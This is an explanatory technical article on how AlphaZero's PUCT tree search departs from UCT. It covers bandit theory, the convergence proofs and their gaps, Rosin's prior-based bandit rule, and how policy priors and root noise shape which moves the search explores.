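# AlphaZero's neural-guided tree search and the guarantees it gives up

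## Game trees, Monte Carlo tree search and the UCT rule

AlphaZero is a program from the London company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It learned all three games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and in a 100-game match in 2017 it beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, without losing a game. AlphaZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses repeated trials to explore some of the ways a game could continue and spends most of those trials on moves that look good. The standard form of MCTS uses a selection rule called UCT, which has been proven to find the best move if the search runs long enough. AlphaZero changes UCT in two places, using a neural network in each. The changed search plays far better with the same number of trials, but the proof as it stands does not apply to it.

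### The game tree and perfect play

In chess, shogi and Go, two players take turns with no chance or hidden information, so the rules alone determine which positions can follow another. The game tree has the opening position as its root, and each position branches to every position that one legal move can produce, until the game ends. Each finished game at the bottom of the tree has a result, for instance +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

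Every position in the tree also has a minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. This value is computed backwards from the finished games. A position takes the highest value among the next positions if the first player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. Hoffmann's *Game Tree Search, Learning Architectures* teaches the rule with a tree of three moves and three replies to each. The replies lead to payoffs of 3, 12 and 8 after the first move, 2, 4 and 6 after the second, and 14, 5 and 2 after the third. The opponent will pick the lowest payoff each time, so the moves are worth 3, 2 and 2, and the first is best. The third move could lead to the highest payoff, 14, but only if the opponent blundered.

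This procedure solves any finite game in principle, but it would take far too long for chess or Go. A game with about *b* legal moves per position that lasts about *d* moves has roughly *b*<sup>*d*</sup> lines of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts *b* at 35 and *d* at 80 for chess, and at 250 and 150 for Go, which gives about 10<sup>123</sup> lines for chess and 10<sup>360</sup> for Go. Many lines reach the same position through different move orders, but there are still too many distinct positions to search. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives 10<sup>47</sup> for chess and more than 10<sup>170</sup> for Go. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second in its match against AlphaZero, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement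 Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). At that speed, visiting every chess position once would take more than 10<sup>31</sup> years.

Chess programs got around this by stopping the search after a limited number of moves and scoring the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up things like material and king safety. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the answer. Programs that combined the two beat the human world champions in chess, checkers and Othello. The approach failed in Go because nobody could write a good enough formula. A player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position to compensate, and as late as 2012 Gelly and colleagues wrote that the best formulas judged Go positions at a beginner's level.

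### Estimating a position by playing it out

The alternative to the formula is to play the game to the end. A rollout is a quick game played from the position to a finish, with moves drawn at random or from some simple randomized policy (a policy is any rule for choosing moves). The average result of many rollouts is the estimate. Randomness matters because a fixed rule would produce the same continuation every time, and every rollout would repeat any mistake in it.

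Averages over random play can still be badly wrong about perfect play. Fu (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gives a tic-tac-toe position in which X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move. If O takes a third corner, it threatens to complete a diagonal, but X's block creates two threats at once and wins. X's other four possible replies all let O win on the next turn. The corner move therefore scores well on average against random replies, even though it loses by force to a competent opponent.

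More rollouts from the same position do not fix this, since they only measure the wrong average more precisely. To fix it, the replies must improve as results come in, which requires storing those results in a tree. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, did this in Crazy Stone, a program for Go on the small 9×9 board that went on to win the gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad. Earlier Go programs had used rollouts to discard weak-looking moves permanently. Coulom thought this was dangerous inside a tree, because a move may look bad until the search finds the strong follow-up that justifies it. Crazy Stone instead gave weak-looking moves fewer simulations, but never zero.

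### One simulation, step by step

MCTS starts with a tree that contains only the current position and grows it by running simulations. Each simulation is one pass from the root down to a leaf and back. For every move in the tree, the program stores a visit count (how many simulations went through the move) and the total of their results. A simulation has four steps.

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest score, goes to the resulting position, picks again, and continues until it steps outside the tree built so far. The position where that happens is the leaf.
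2. Expansion. The program adds the new position to the tree, with empty statistics. Usually it adds one position per simulation, which keeps memory in check.
3. Evaluation. A rollout from the leaf to the end of the game produces a result.
4. Backup. The program returns along the path to the root, adds one to the visit count of every move on it and adds the result to each total. A win for one side is a loss for the other, so many implementations flip the sign of the result at each turn, and each player then simply prefers the higher number.

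When time runs out, the program plays one of the moves from the root. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, played the most visited move, while the original form of UCT played the one with the highest average result.

In the backup step, minimax would pass the value of the best reply up the tree, whereas plain MCTS uses the average over all the replies tried, including bad ones. Coulom compared the two on 1,500 positions, measuring error against the value that the search reached with twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the root-mean-square error was 6.4 points of Go score for the average and 41.7 for the maximum. The maximum was nearly always too high, because with few trials the move with the best record is likely to be the luckiest one. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was more accurate, with an error of 1.5 points against 1.9 for the average. Averaging is therefore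 safer early on, and it does little harm later if the selection step gives nearly all the visits to good replies.

### Choosing among uncertain options

Gelly and colleagues draw a small search tree whose root has three moves. The first has lost its only simulation, the second has won 6 out of 7, and the third 2 out of 3. A program that always chose the move with the highest average would never try the first move again, even though that move has lost only one random game.

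Statisticians know this as the multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces *K* machines. Each pays a random amount between 0 and 1, with an average that the gambler does not know, and the only way to learn about a machine is to spend a play on it. The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not having played the best machine every time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define it after *n* plays as

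$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mu_j\,\mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]$$

where μ<sub>*j*</sub> is the true average of machine *j*, μ\* is the highest of these averages, and E[*T*<sub>*j*</sub>(*n*)] is the expected number of plays that machine *j* receives. A gambler who plays at random some fixed share of the time, say one play in ten, has regret that grows in proportion to *n*, because the wasted plays never stop. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that no strategy can do better, in the long run, than regret that grows like the logarithm of *n*.

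Auer and colleagues gave a simple rule, UCB1, that reaches this logarithmic rate. Play each machine once, and from then on play the machine with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where x̄<sub>*j*</sub> is machine *j*'s average payoff so far, *n*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of times the gambler has played it, and *n* is the number of plays in all. The name stands for "upper confidence bound". A standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities (the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound) shows that the true average exceeds this sum with probability at most *n*<sup>−4</sup>. The rule thus treats each machine as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. If the optimism is right, the gambler has found a good machine; if it is wrong, the extra plays shrink that machine's bonus.

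Let Δ be the gap between the true averages of the best machine and some worse machine. UCB1 can play the worse machine only if the best machine's observed average is below its true average by more than its bonus, the worse machine's observed average is above its true average by more than its bonus, or Δ is less than twice the worse machine's bonus. The first two conditions are so rare that together they add fewer than five plays on average, however long the game lasts. The third fails once the worse machine has had 8 ln *n* / Δ² plays. For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 total plays, the worse machine's expected number of plays is therefore at most about 9,200. This proof requires each machine's true average to stay constant.

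### The UCT rule

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied UCB1 to trees, hence the name UCT. Their idea was to treat the choice of a move at every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem, with the moves as the machines and the results of simulations as the payoffs. At a position, the rule selects the move *a* with the highest

$$\mathrm{UCT}(a) = \frac{W_a}{n_a} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

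Here *n*<sub>*a*</sub> is the visit count of move *a*, *W*<sub>*a*</sub> is the total result of those visits from the viewpoint of the player to move, and *N* is the total visit count of all moves at the position. The constant *c* sets the weight of exploration. With *c* = √2 the rule is exactly UCB1. The search tries unvisited moves first, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

With *c* = √2 and *N* = 1 + 7 + 3 = 11, the three moves in the tree above have these scores.

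| Move | Wins / visits | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 / 1 | 0.00 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Second | 6 / 7 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.68 |
| Third | 2 / 3 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 1.93 |

The next simulation goes to the first move, which has never won. If it loses again, its score falls to 1.58 and the third move's rises slightly to 1.95, so the third move is visited next. If it wins, its score is 2.08 and it gets another visit. The second move has the best record and will eventually get most of the visits if its average holds up, but it is not visited next in either case. With *c* = 0.2, the bonuses would be so small that the second move would get the next simulation instead of the first.

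The bandit proof assumes that each move's expected payoff stays fixed, which is not true in a tree search. The payoff of a move at the root depends on the choices the search makes further down, and those choices change as the search gathers results. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root still goes to zero as the number of simulations grows.

They also tested the rule on artificial games in which, as in Go, a count at the end decides the winner. Some trees had two moves per position and were twenty moves deep, and others had eight moves per position and were eight moves deep. When rollouts were spread evenly over the moves, the rate of wrong choices levelled off at a substantial value. UCT's error rate went to zero after on the order of *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> simulations, about the number of positions alpha-beta needed. For the first kind of tree,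 that is about a thousand simulations, out of a million possible games. The experiments used a bonus adjusted for depth, so they do not test the exact formula above.

MCTS greatly improved Go programs within a few years. The strongest older programs had ranked around 6 kyu, an amateur club level, on the KGS server. By 2012 Zen, a program built on MCTS, ranked at 4 dan, among the top 5 per cent of roughly 30,000 ranked players there, though professionals could still give such programs a handicap of six or seven stones and have a competitive game. By then the strongest programs had already departed from the theory. MoGo, one of the leaders, also credited a move with the results of simulations in which the same side played it later on, and with this extra information it played best with *c* = 0, meaning no exploration bonus. That setting gives up UCT's guarantee, which requires *c* to be large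 enough. Gelly and colleagues suggest that the loss hardly matters in practice, because a search visits the vast majority of its positions only a few times, far too few for the theorem's long-run result to apply.

### From UCT to AlphaZero

DeepMind's programs kept the tree but used neural networks to guide the search. A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. The search uses this probability as the move's prior, and the selection rule, PUCT, multiplies the move's exploration bonus by it. A value network takes a position and estimates the result of the game. In self-play, the program trains on games it plays against itself.

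AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues described the program in *Nature* in January 2016, and that March it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo had two separate networks, began its training on human games, and ran rollouts alongside its value network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which merged the two networks into one, learned only from self-play and used no rollouts. The AlphaZero preprint of December 2017 extended this method to chess and shogi. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), appeared in *Science* on 7 December 2018.

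## What is proved about UCT

UCT finds the best move if it runs for long enough, and the proof is short. Proving how fast it does so is harder. Kocsis and Szepesvári gave a rate in 2006, but Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in the proof and proved a slower rate for a version of UCT with a different exploration bonus.

### The 2006 theorem

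Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem covers any decision problem that ends after at most *D* steps, with *K* actions at each step and rewards between 0 and 1. It applies to a board game if we set *D* to the length of the longest possible game and give a reward only at the end. It uses UCT with every bonus multiplied by *D*, since rewards at every step could add up to *D*. As the number of simulations *n* grows, the average result at the root approaches the value of best play, with an expected error of order log *n* / *n*. The probability that the move with the highest average is not the best falls to zero at least as fast as some power of 1/*n*.

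Leaving constants aside, log *n* / *n* is about 0.007 after a thousand simulations and 0.000014 after a million. The constants matter, though, and the paper does not compute them, so the theorem gives no error for any particular number of simulations. The bound on the probability of a wrong move is

$$P(\text{wrong move}) \le C\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^2}$$

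where Δ is the gap in value between the best move and the next best, and *C* and ρ are unspecified constants. With a gap of 0.1 and ρ = 1, the exponent is about 0.000004. Halving the bound would then take 2<sup>259,200</sup> times as many simulations.

UCT does far better than that in experiments, including those on artificial games in the same paper. Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted an algorithm that has a small error if stopped early and converges to the best move if it keeps running. They proved convergence, but their evidence for a small error after early stopping is experimental. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) shows that the number of simulations UCT needs can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree, so no general guarantee of reasonable speed is possible.

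### Why the search finds the best move

The argument works upwards from the end of the game. In Fu's tic-tac-toe trap, for example, X has one winning reply to O's corner move and four losing ones. If we assume for simplicity that each reply always returns its true result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, X's choice is an ordinary bandit problem with five machines.

UCT never stops trying any of the five replies, because ln *N* keeps growing while the visit count of an untried reply stays fixed. But visits to the losing replies grow only like ln *N*, as with UCB1's slot machines, so their share of the total keeps shrinking. With *c* = √2, the visit counts are as follows.

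| Visits to O's corner move | Visits to X's winning reply | O's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 76 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 953 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 9,932 | 0.007 |

A position's average is the average of its moves' averages, weighted by visits. As the best reply receives nearly all of the visits, O's average for the corner move approaches 0, its minimax value. With random replies, it would stay at 0.80.

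One level up, O chooses among several moves whose payoffs change as the search below them improves. The corner move, for example, looks excellent at first and then worse. But each move's average payoff settles at a fixed number, and once the averages are close to their final values, the reasoning about X's replies also applies to O's moves. UCT keeps trying all of them, but the poor ones take a vanishing share of visits, so the average at O's position approaches the value of O's best move. The same argument then applies to each position above, up to the root.

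Rollouts made while the search is building the tree do not prevent this. A finite game has finitely many positions, so the tree eventually contains all of them, and every simulation then ends in a finished game with an exact result. The earlier rollouts remain in the averages, but their weight goes to zero.

### The gap in the proof

This argument establishes the limit but not the rate of convergence. Finding the rate also requires knowing how likely an average is to be misleading after a given number of visits, at every level of the tree.

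For a slot machine with a fixed average and independent payoffs, the probability that the observed average is off by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of plays. The logarithm in UCB1's bonus comes from this fact. Kocsis and Szepesvári assumed that payoffs at higher levels of the tree behave the same way, apart from some drift, and argued that if this holds at one level, it holds at the next.

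The full proof for UCT, in a 2006 report by Kocsis, Szepesvári and Willemson, uses a lemma that requires certain random quantities to be conditionally independent. Shah and colleagues found that this step fails because the search chooses each visit based on the results of earlier ones, so the quantities are not conditionally independent. They cite a personal communication from Szepesvári as their source for saying that the proof is incomplete.

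The step probably cannot be repaired in its original form. In 2009 Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed that the regret of UCB is not exponentially concentrated even when every machine has a fixed average. The chance that the best machine pays nothing on its first *k* plays falls exponentially with *k*. But UCB gives a machine with a bad record only about ln *t* of the first *t* plays, so an unlucky run of length ln *t* is enough to spoil all *t* of them, and the chance of such a run falls only as a power of *t*. In 2011 Salomon and Audibert proved that no strategy can avoid this unless it knows in advance how many plays it will get.

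The original assumption therefore holds at the lowest level of the tree, where payoffs are independent, but fails above it, as *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) also points out. UCT still converges in a finite game, because the convergence proof works up from the end of the game and never uses concentration. The gap affects the rates of log *n* / *n* for the estimate and a power of 1/*n* for the probability of a wrong move.

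### The polynomial bonus

Shah and colleagues started from a weaker assumption that does carry over from one level to the next. Let X̄<sub>*n*</sub> be the average of a move's first *n* results and μ the number it settles at. They assume that there are constants β > 1, ξ > 0 and η between ½ and 1 (½ included) such that, for every *n* and every *z* ≥ 1,

$$P\left(|n\bar{X}_n - n\mu| \ge n^{\eta} z\right) \le \frac{\beta}{z^{\xi}}$$

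With η = ½, this means that the total of *n* results is off by more than *z*√*n* with a probability that falls like a power of *z*. The bonus that matches this assumption, for a move with *s* visits at a position with *t* visits, is

$$B_{t,s} = \frac{\beta^{1/\xi}\, t^{\eta(1-\eta)}}{s^{1-\eta}}$$

which for η = ½ is proportional to *t*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*s*. UCT's bonus is proportional to √(ln *t*)/√*s*. At 10,000 visits *t*<sup>1/4</sup> is 10 and √(ln *t*) is 3; at a million they are 32 and 3.7. The new bonus therefore explores much more, and a poor move gets on the order of √*n* visits instead of ln *n*. That is still a vanishing share.

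Their main technical result is that if every move at a position satisfies the assumption and the search uses this bonus, then the average at the position satisfies it too, with different constants. The 2006 proof lacked this step. For η = ½, the exponent ξ falls to ξ/4 − 1 at each level up the tree. The proof needs ξ to be above 8 at the level just below the root, so for a search ten moves deep it has to be above 2.4 million at the leaves. Independent payoffs satisfy the assumption for any finite ξ if β is large enough, so the proof still holds, but its constants don't show how the search performs in practice.

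Shah and colleagues apply this to a search that always stops at depth *H* and asks some existing estimate for the value of the position there. Write *V*\*(*s*) for the true value of the root position *s*, and V̂<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*) for the search's estimate after *n* simulations. They prove that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat{V}_n(s)] - V^*(s)\right| \le \gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O\left(n^{\eta-1}\right)$$

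The second term is the error from having only *n* simulations. At best, with η = ½, it shrinks like 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many simulations cut it by a factor of ten. The first term does not depend on *n*. In it, ε<sub>0</sub> is the largest error that the leaf estimate makes at any position, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Every level of look-ahead multiplies the worst possible leaf error by γ. If the estimate is off by up to 0.2 and γ is 0.99, the remaining error is up to 0.18 for a search ten moves deep and up to 0.03 for one 200 moves deep.

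The theorem requires γ below 1, but chess and Go have no discount (γ = 1), since a win on move 200 counts as much as a win on move 40. Without a discount, taking the maximum or minimum of several values that are each off by at most ε<sub>0</sub> gives a result that is also off by at most ε<sub>0</sub>. Look-ahead therefore does not increase the worst-case error, but it does not reduce it either unless the search reaches the end of the game. Extra simulations at a fixed depth only bring the search closer to the minimax value of the inaccurate estimates.

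The theorem also assumes that moves are deterministic, as they are in chess, shogi and Go. It assumes that each position has a single best move, which is false when two moves win. Kocsis and Szepesvári assumed a single best move too, and wrote that the general case follows easily. The bonus constants needed for the guarantee depend on the gap between the best move and the next best, which a program does not know before it searches. Cömer and colleagues say that one would have to estimate this gap.

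Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero's bonus is also polynomial, proportional to √*t*/*s*, and call it qualitatively similar to theirs. However, their theorem does not cover it, because dividing by *s* instead of √*s* would correspond to η = 0, and the proof requires η to be at least ½.

### Extensions

The same paper also analyses a training loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero's. In each round, the search improves the value estimates at some randomly sampled positions. A nearest-neighbour rule then extends the improvement to all the others by giving each position the average estimate of the sampled positions near it. The search uses these new estimates at its leaves in the next round. To get the error below ε everywhere, the loop needs about ε<sup>−(4+*d*)</sup> moves of simulated play, where *d* is the number of coordinates that describe a position. Any method needs at least about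 ε<sup>−(2+*d*)</sup>, so the loop is close to optimal.

This result describes the worst case, which requires an impractical amount of play when the number of coordinates, *d*, is large. If the 361 points of a Go board were the coordinates, halving the error would take about 10<sup>110</sup> times as much play. The proof also assumes that nearby positions have similar values, but in Go a single stone can decide the game.

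In *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) extended the polynomial bonus and the training loop to games where two players alternate, with the same amount of play up to logarithmic factors. They also proved, more generally, that any such loop converges if the search reliably shrinks the error, the learning method spreads the improvement to positions it has not seen, and the program visits enough different positions. They verified all three conditions for nearest neighbours. They wrote that fully proving the second condition for deep neural networks seemed beyond existing techniques.

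Cömer and colleagues added chance to the analysis, so that a move leads to one of several positions with fixed probabilities, as in a dice game. They show that the random draws preserve the kind of concentration that the polynomial bonus needs. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) takes the same approach for a player who wants to avoid risk. It first proves the result for a bandit with drifting payoffs, then extends it up the tree.

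### Four conditions

Guarantees of this kind rest on four conditions.

1. Every move is tried without end. If the search stops visiting a move, it can never correct a wrong first impression of it. UCT meets this condition because ln *N* grows without limit. MoGo's setting of *c* = 0 does not.
2. Leaf errors lose their influence. In plain UCT this happens because the tree keeps growing until simulations end in finished games, and the early rollouts become a negligible part of the averages. If the search stops at a fixed depth, only a discount can shrink the leaf error, and without one it can reach the root at full size.
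3. The bonus fits the drifting rewards. It has to be large enough to outweigh both bad luck and the drift that comes from the search below, and small enough that poor moves still take a vanishing share of visits. UCT's logarithmic bonus is enough for convergence in a finite game, but the rates that Shah, Xie and Xu proved need the polynomial one.
4. The simulator is exact. The program has to know which position follows each move, when the game is over and who has won. For chess, shogi and Go the rules supply all of this. In a game with dice, the simulator also has to draw the outcomes with their true probabilities.

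## How the policy network steers the search

UCT tries every legal move at a position once before it tries any move twice. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, this takes 250 simulations at the root, and AlphaZero ran only 800 per move in training games. The other 550 would give each move about two more visits, so the search would barely look past the opponent's first reply. AlphaZero's PUCT rule avoids this by using the policy network's priors to simulate high-prior moves earlier than low-prior ones.

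### The PUCT rule

At each position, the search selects the move *a* with the highest

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(a) = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

*Q*<sub>*a*</sub> is the move's average result, *W*<sub>*a*</sub>/*n*<sub>*a*</sub> in UCT, and *P*<sub>*a*</sub> is its prior. The visit counts *n*<sub>*a*</sub> and *N* are the same as in UCT. The constant *c* is not quite constant. It grows with the visits to the position:

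$$c = 1.25 + \ln\frac{N + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

These numbers come from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns the rules of a game for itself and keeps AlphaZero's constants for board games. The value of *c* is 1.29 at 800 simulations, 3.06 at 100,000, and 5.2 at a million.

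| | UCT | PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a move | Average result | Average result |
| Role of the prior | None | Multiplies the bonus |
| Bonus grows with the position's visits like | √(ln *N*) | √*N* |
| Bonus shrinks with the move's own visits like | 1/√*n* | 1/(1 + *n*) |
| Constant | Fixed | Grows slowly |
| Unvisited moves | Always come first | Wait according to their prior |

The small tree from the first section had three moves, which had won 0 of 1, 6 of 7 and 2 of 3 simulations. UCT chose the first move for the next simulation. Suppose a policy network gives the three moves priors of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With *c* = 1.25, their PUCT scores are 0.21, 1.17 and 0.98, so PUCT chooses the second move. If the first two priors were swapped, the scores would be 1.24, 0.91 and 0.98, and PUCT would choose the first move, as UCT did.

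With the original priors, the second and third moves have the same bonus, 0.31. Their visit counts plus one are 8 and 4, the same ratio as their priors. More generally, PUCT divides its simulations among equally good moves roughly in proportion to their priors. If a move's average stays below the best move's by Δ, the search keeps visiting it until its bonus falls to about Δ, which gives it about *cP*√*N*/Δ visits. UCT would give it about *c*² ln *N*/Δ². For a gap of 0.1 and a prior of 0.01, that is about 520 visits out of a million under PUCT and 2,800 under UCT with *c* = √2. After 100 million simulations, it is about 9,800 under PUCT and 3,700 under UCT. Under both rules, the move's share of visits goes to zero as the number of simulations grows.

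### Rosin's bandit with a prior

The idea of giving a bandit rule a prior comes from Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, which appeared in a journal version in 2011. Go programs already had crude ways to guess good moves, and Rosin wanted to know what such guesses were worth in theory. In this setting the gambler receives a weight *M*<sub>*i*</sub> for each machine before the first play. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Rosin's rule, PUCB (for "predictor + UCB"), plays the machine with the highest value of

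$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2 s_i}} - \frac{2}{M_i}\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{t}}$$

on play number *t*, where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of times the gambler has played machine *i*. The first two terms are UCB1 with a slightly smaller constant. The third is a penalty, which is large for machines with a low weight and shrinks as play goes on. A machine that the gambler has never played gets an average of 1, the highest possible payoff, and no bonus.

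Rosin proved that the expected regret after *n* plays is at most

$$\frac{17}{M_*}\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

where *M*<sub>\*</sub> is the weight of the best machine. The weights must add up to 1, so only a few machines can have a large one. At most 2/*M*<sub>\*</sub> machines have more than half the best machine's weight, and these are the serious competitors. All the others together add at most 3√(*n* ln *n*) to the regret, apart from their first plays and runs of bad luck.

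UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √(*Kn* ln *n*) for *K* machines. Constants aside, the prior improves on this bound if the best machine's weight, *M*<sub>\*</sub>, is above 1/√*K*, which is about 6 per cent for 250 moves. If the predictor gives every machine the same weight, the bound is worse than UCB1's because it grows with *K* instead of √*K*.

The constant of 17 is loose, as Rosin says. Regret can never exceed 1 per play, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below *n*, the number of plays. That takes about 10,700 plays when the best machine has a weight of 0.5, and about 370,000 when it has a weight of 0.1.

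AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use variants of Rosin's rule that share one form and differ from the original in almost every part. The prior multiplies a bonus instead of setting a penalty. The bonus contains √*N*/(1 + *n*) instead of the square root of a logarithm, so the inequality behind UCB1 no longer justifies it. Rosin's theorem, like UCB1's, also requires fixed average payoffs, which a tree does not provide.

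The search doesn't have to use the network's probabilities directly as weights. Rosin shows that if the probabilities are exactly right, the weights that minimise the bound are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. Two moves with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would then get weights of 0.91 and 0.09.

Nobody has published a complete proof deriving PUCT from PUCB, according to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025). Researchers generally assume that DeepMind found the formula by experiment, though later work did show that PUCT approximately solves an optimisation problem that trades value against closeness to the prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe their search as converging to the minimax value, but the theorem they cite, by Kocsis and Szepesvári, is about UCT.

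*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that the priors from AlphaGo's network were good enough for the program to drop the extra statistics that MoGo and most other Go programs relied on. AlphaGo also explored considerably more than those programs did.

### How long an unlikely move waits

Suppose that one move has had nearly all the visits at a position, and that another has had none. The leading move's bonus is close to zero, because its visit count is almost *N*. The unvisited move has *n* = 0, so its bonus is *cP*√*N*. If its starting value is lower than the leading move's average by a gap *g*, the search first tries it when *cP*√*N* reaches *g*, that is, at about

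$$N = \left(\frac{g}{cP}\right)^2$$

If the prior is ten times smaller, the wait is a hundred times longer. The waits below are for a gap of 0.5, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1.

| Prior | Simulations, *c* fixed at 1.25 | Simulations, AlphaZero's growing *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 1,430 |
| 0.001 | 160,000 | 43,000 |

The growth in *c* significantly affects only the last row, where *c* has reached 2.4. The formula omits the leading move's own bonus, so it underestimates short waits. If the waiting move has a prior of 0.1 and the leading move has 0.9, the true wait is about 30 simulations, not the 16 given by the formula.

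With 800 simulations, a move with a gap of 0.5 needs a prior of about 1.4 per cent to get a single visit. The threshold is higher in training runs that use fewer simulations. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a project with limited computing power that started with 300 visits per move and worked up to 800. With AlphaZero's constants, the threshold at 300 visits would be 2.3 per cent. In match play, the threshold is much lower. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second in its match against Stockfish, so even the move with a prior of 0.001 would have had its first visit at the root in about half a second.

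However, *N* in the formula counts the visits to one position, and positions deeper in the tree get far fewer than the root. Suppose a plan needs two unlikely moves, each with a prior of 0.01 and a gap of 0.5, and the opponent has only one sensible reply to the first. The second move gets its first visit once the position before it has had about 1,430 visits. But while the first move still looks bad, it receives only about *cP*√*N*/*g* of the root's *N* simulations, so *N* has to be about 60 million before the first move has received 1,430. The search therefore takes more than ten minutes to try two unlikely moves in a row, compared with a fraction of a second for one.

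Rosin's PUCB would not do better here. If one machine has a weight of 0.99 and an average reward of 0.5, PUCB first tries the other machine, with a weight of 0.01, after about 2.3 million plays. PUCT takes about 1,430 simulations to do the same. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound is useless for the first 50 million plays when the best machine has a weight of 0.01.

### The starting value

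The gap depends on the value the search gives to an untried move, which varies between programs. MuZero scores results from 0 to 1 and starts unvisited moves at 0, as if they were certain losses. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) also treats them as losses, but it scores results from −1 to 1, so they start at −1, and it starts *c* at 2.5 instead of 1.25. The two rules are equivalent because the wider scale doubles every gap.

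With this convention, the gap *g* equals the leading move's average value, so a gap of 0.5 describes an even game. If the leading move averages 0.9, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 3,900 simulations, compared with 1,430 in an even game. If every move so far looks lost, the gap is close to zero and the search soon spreads to the remaining moves. The search is therefore narrowest when it has found a move that seems to win, which makes a mistaken belief that a move wins the hardest to correct.

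Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero, handles unvisited moves differently. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) list its settings in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. By default, an unvisited move starts up to 0.33 below the position's average value, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the gap is about the same whether the player is winning or losing. Leela's *c* starts at 1.745 and grows faster than AlphaZero's. By the formula above, a move with a prior of 0.01 is first tried after about 350 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 13,000.

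Leela also flattens the priors before using them, by raising each to the power 0.74 and rescaling. This flattens them less than Rosin's square roots, which correspond to a power of 0.5. Leela's method turns a prior of 0.001 into about 0.005, depending on the other moves, and the wait drops to around 1,250 simulations.

Researchers are still changing these rules. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite the search code and tested the results on more than 400 games, using PUCT as the reference. Some of the new rules adjust exploration to the number of legal moves. The rule they studied most closely ranked first against 15 established versions of MCTS on all four of their benchmark sets.

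### Noise at the root

In self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors of the moves at the root:

$$P'_a = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a$$

The random numbers η<sub>*a*</sub> come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are never negative and add up to 1. The distribution's parameter α controls how evenly this total is spread among the moves. A small α gives most of it to a few moves and almost nothing to the rest. AlphaZero uses ε = 0.25, with α = 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, because games with more legal moves need a smaller α to have the same effect. Leela's training run used ε = 0.1 and α = 0.12.

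The noise gives a move with a very low prior a chance of being tried in a search of 800 simulations. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, a move with a prior of 0.001 and a gap of 0.5 needs its prior raised to about 0.014 to be tried. The noise raises it that high in about one search in six, compared with about one in 45 in a Go position with 250 legal moves.

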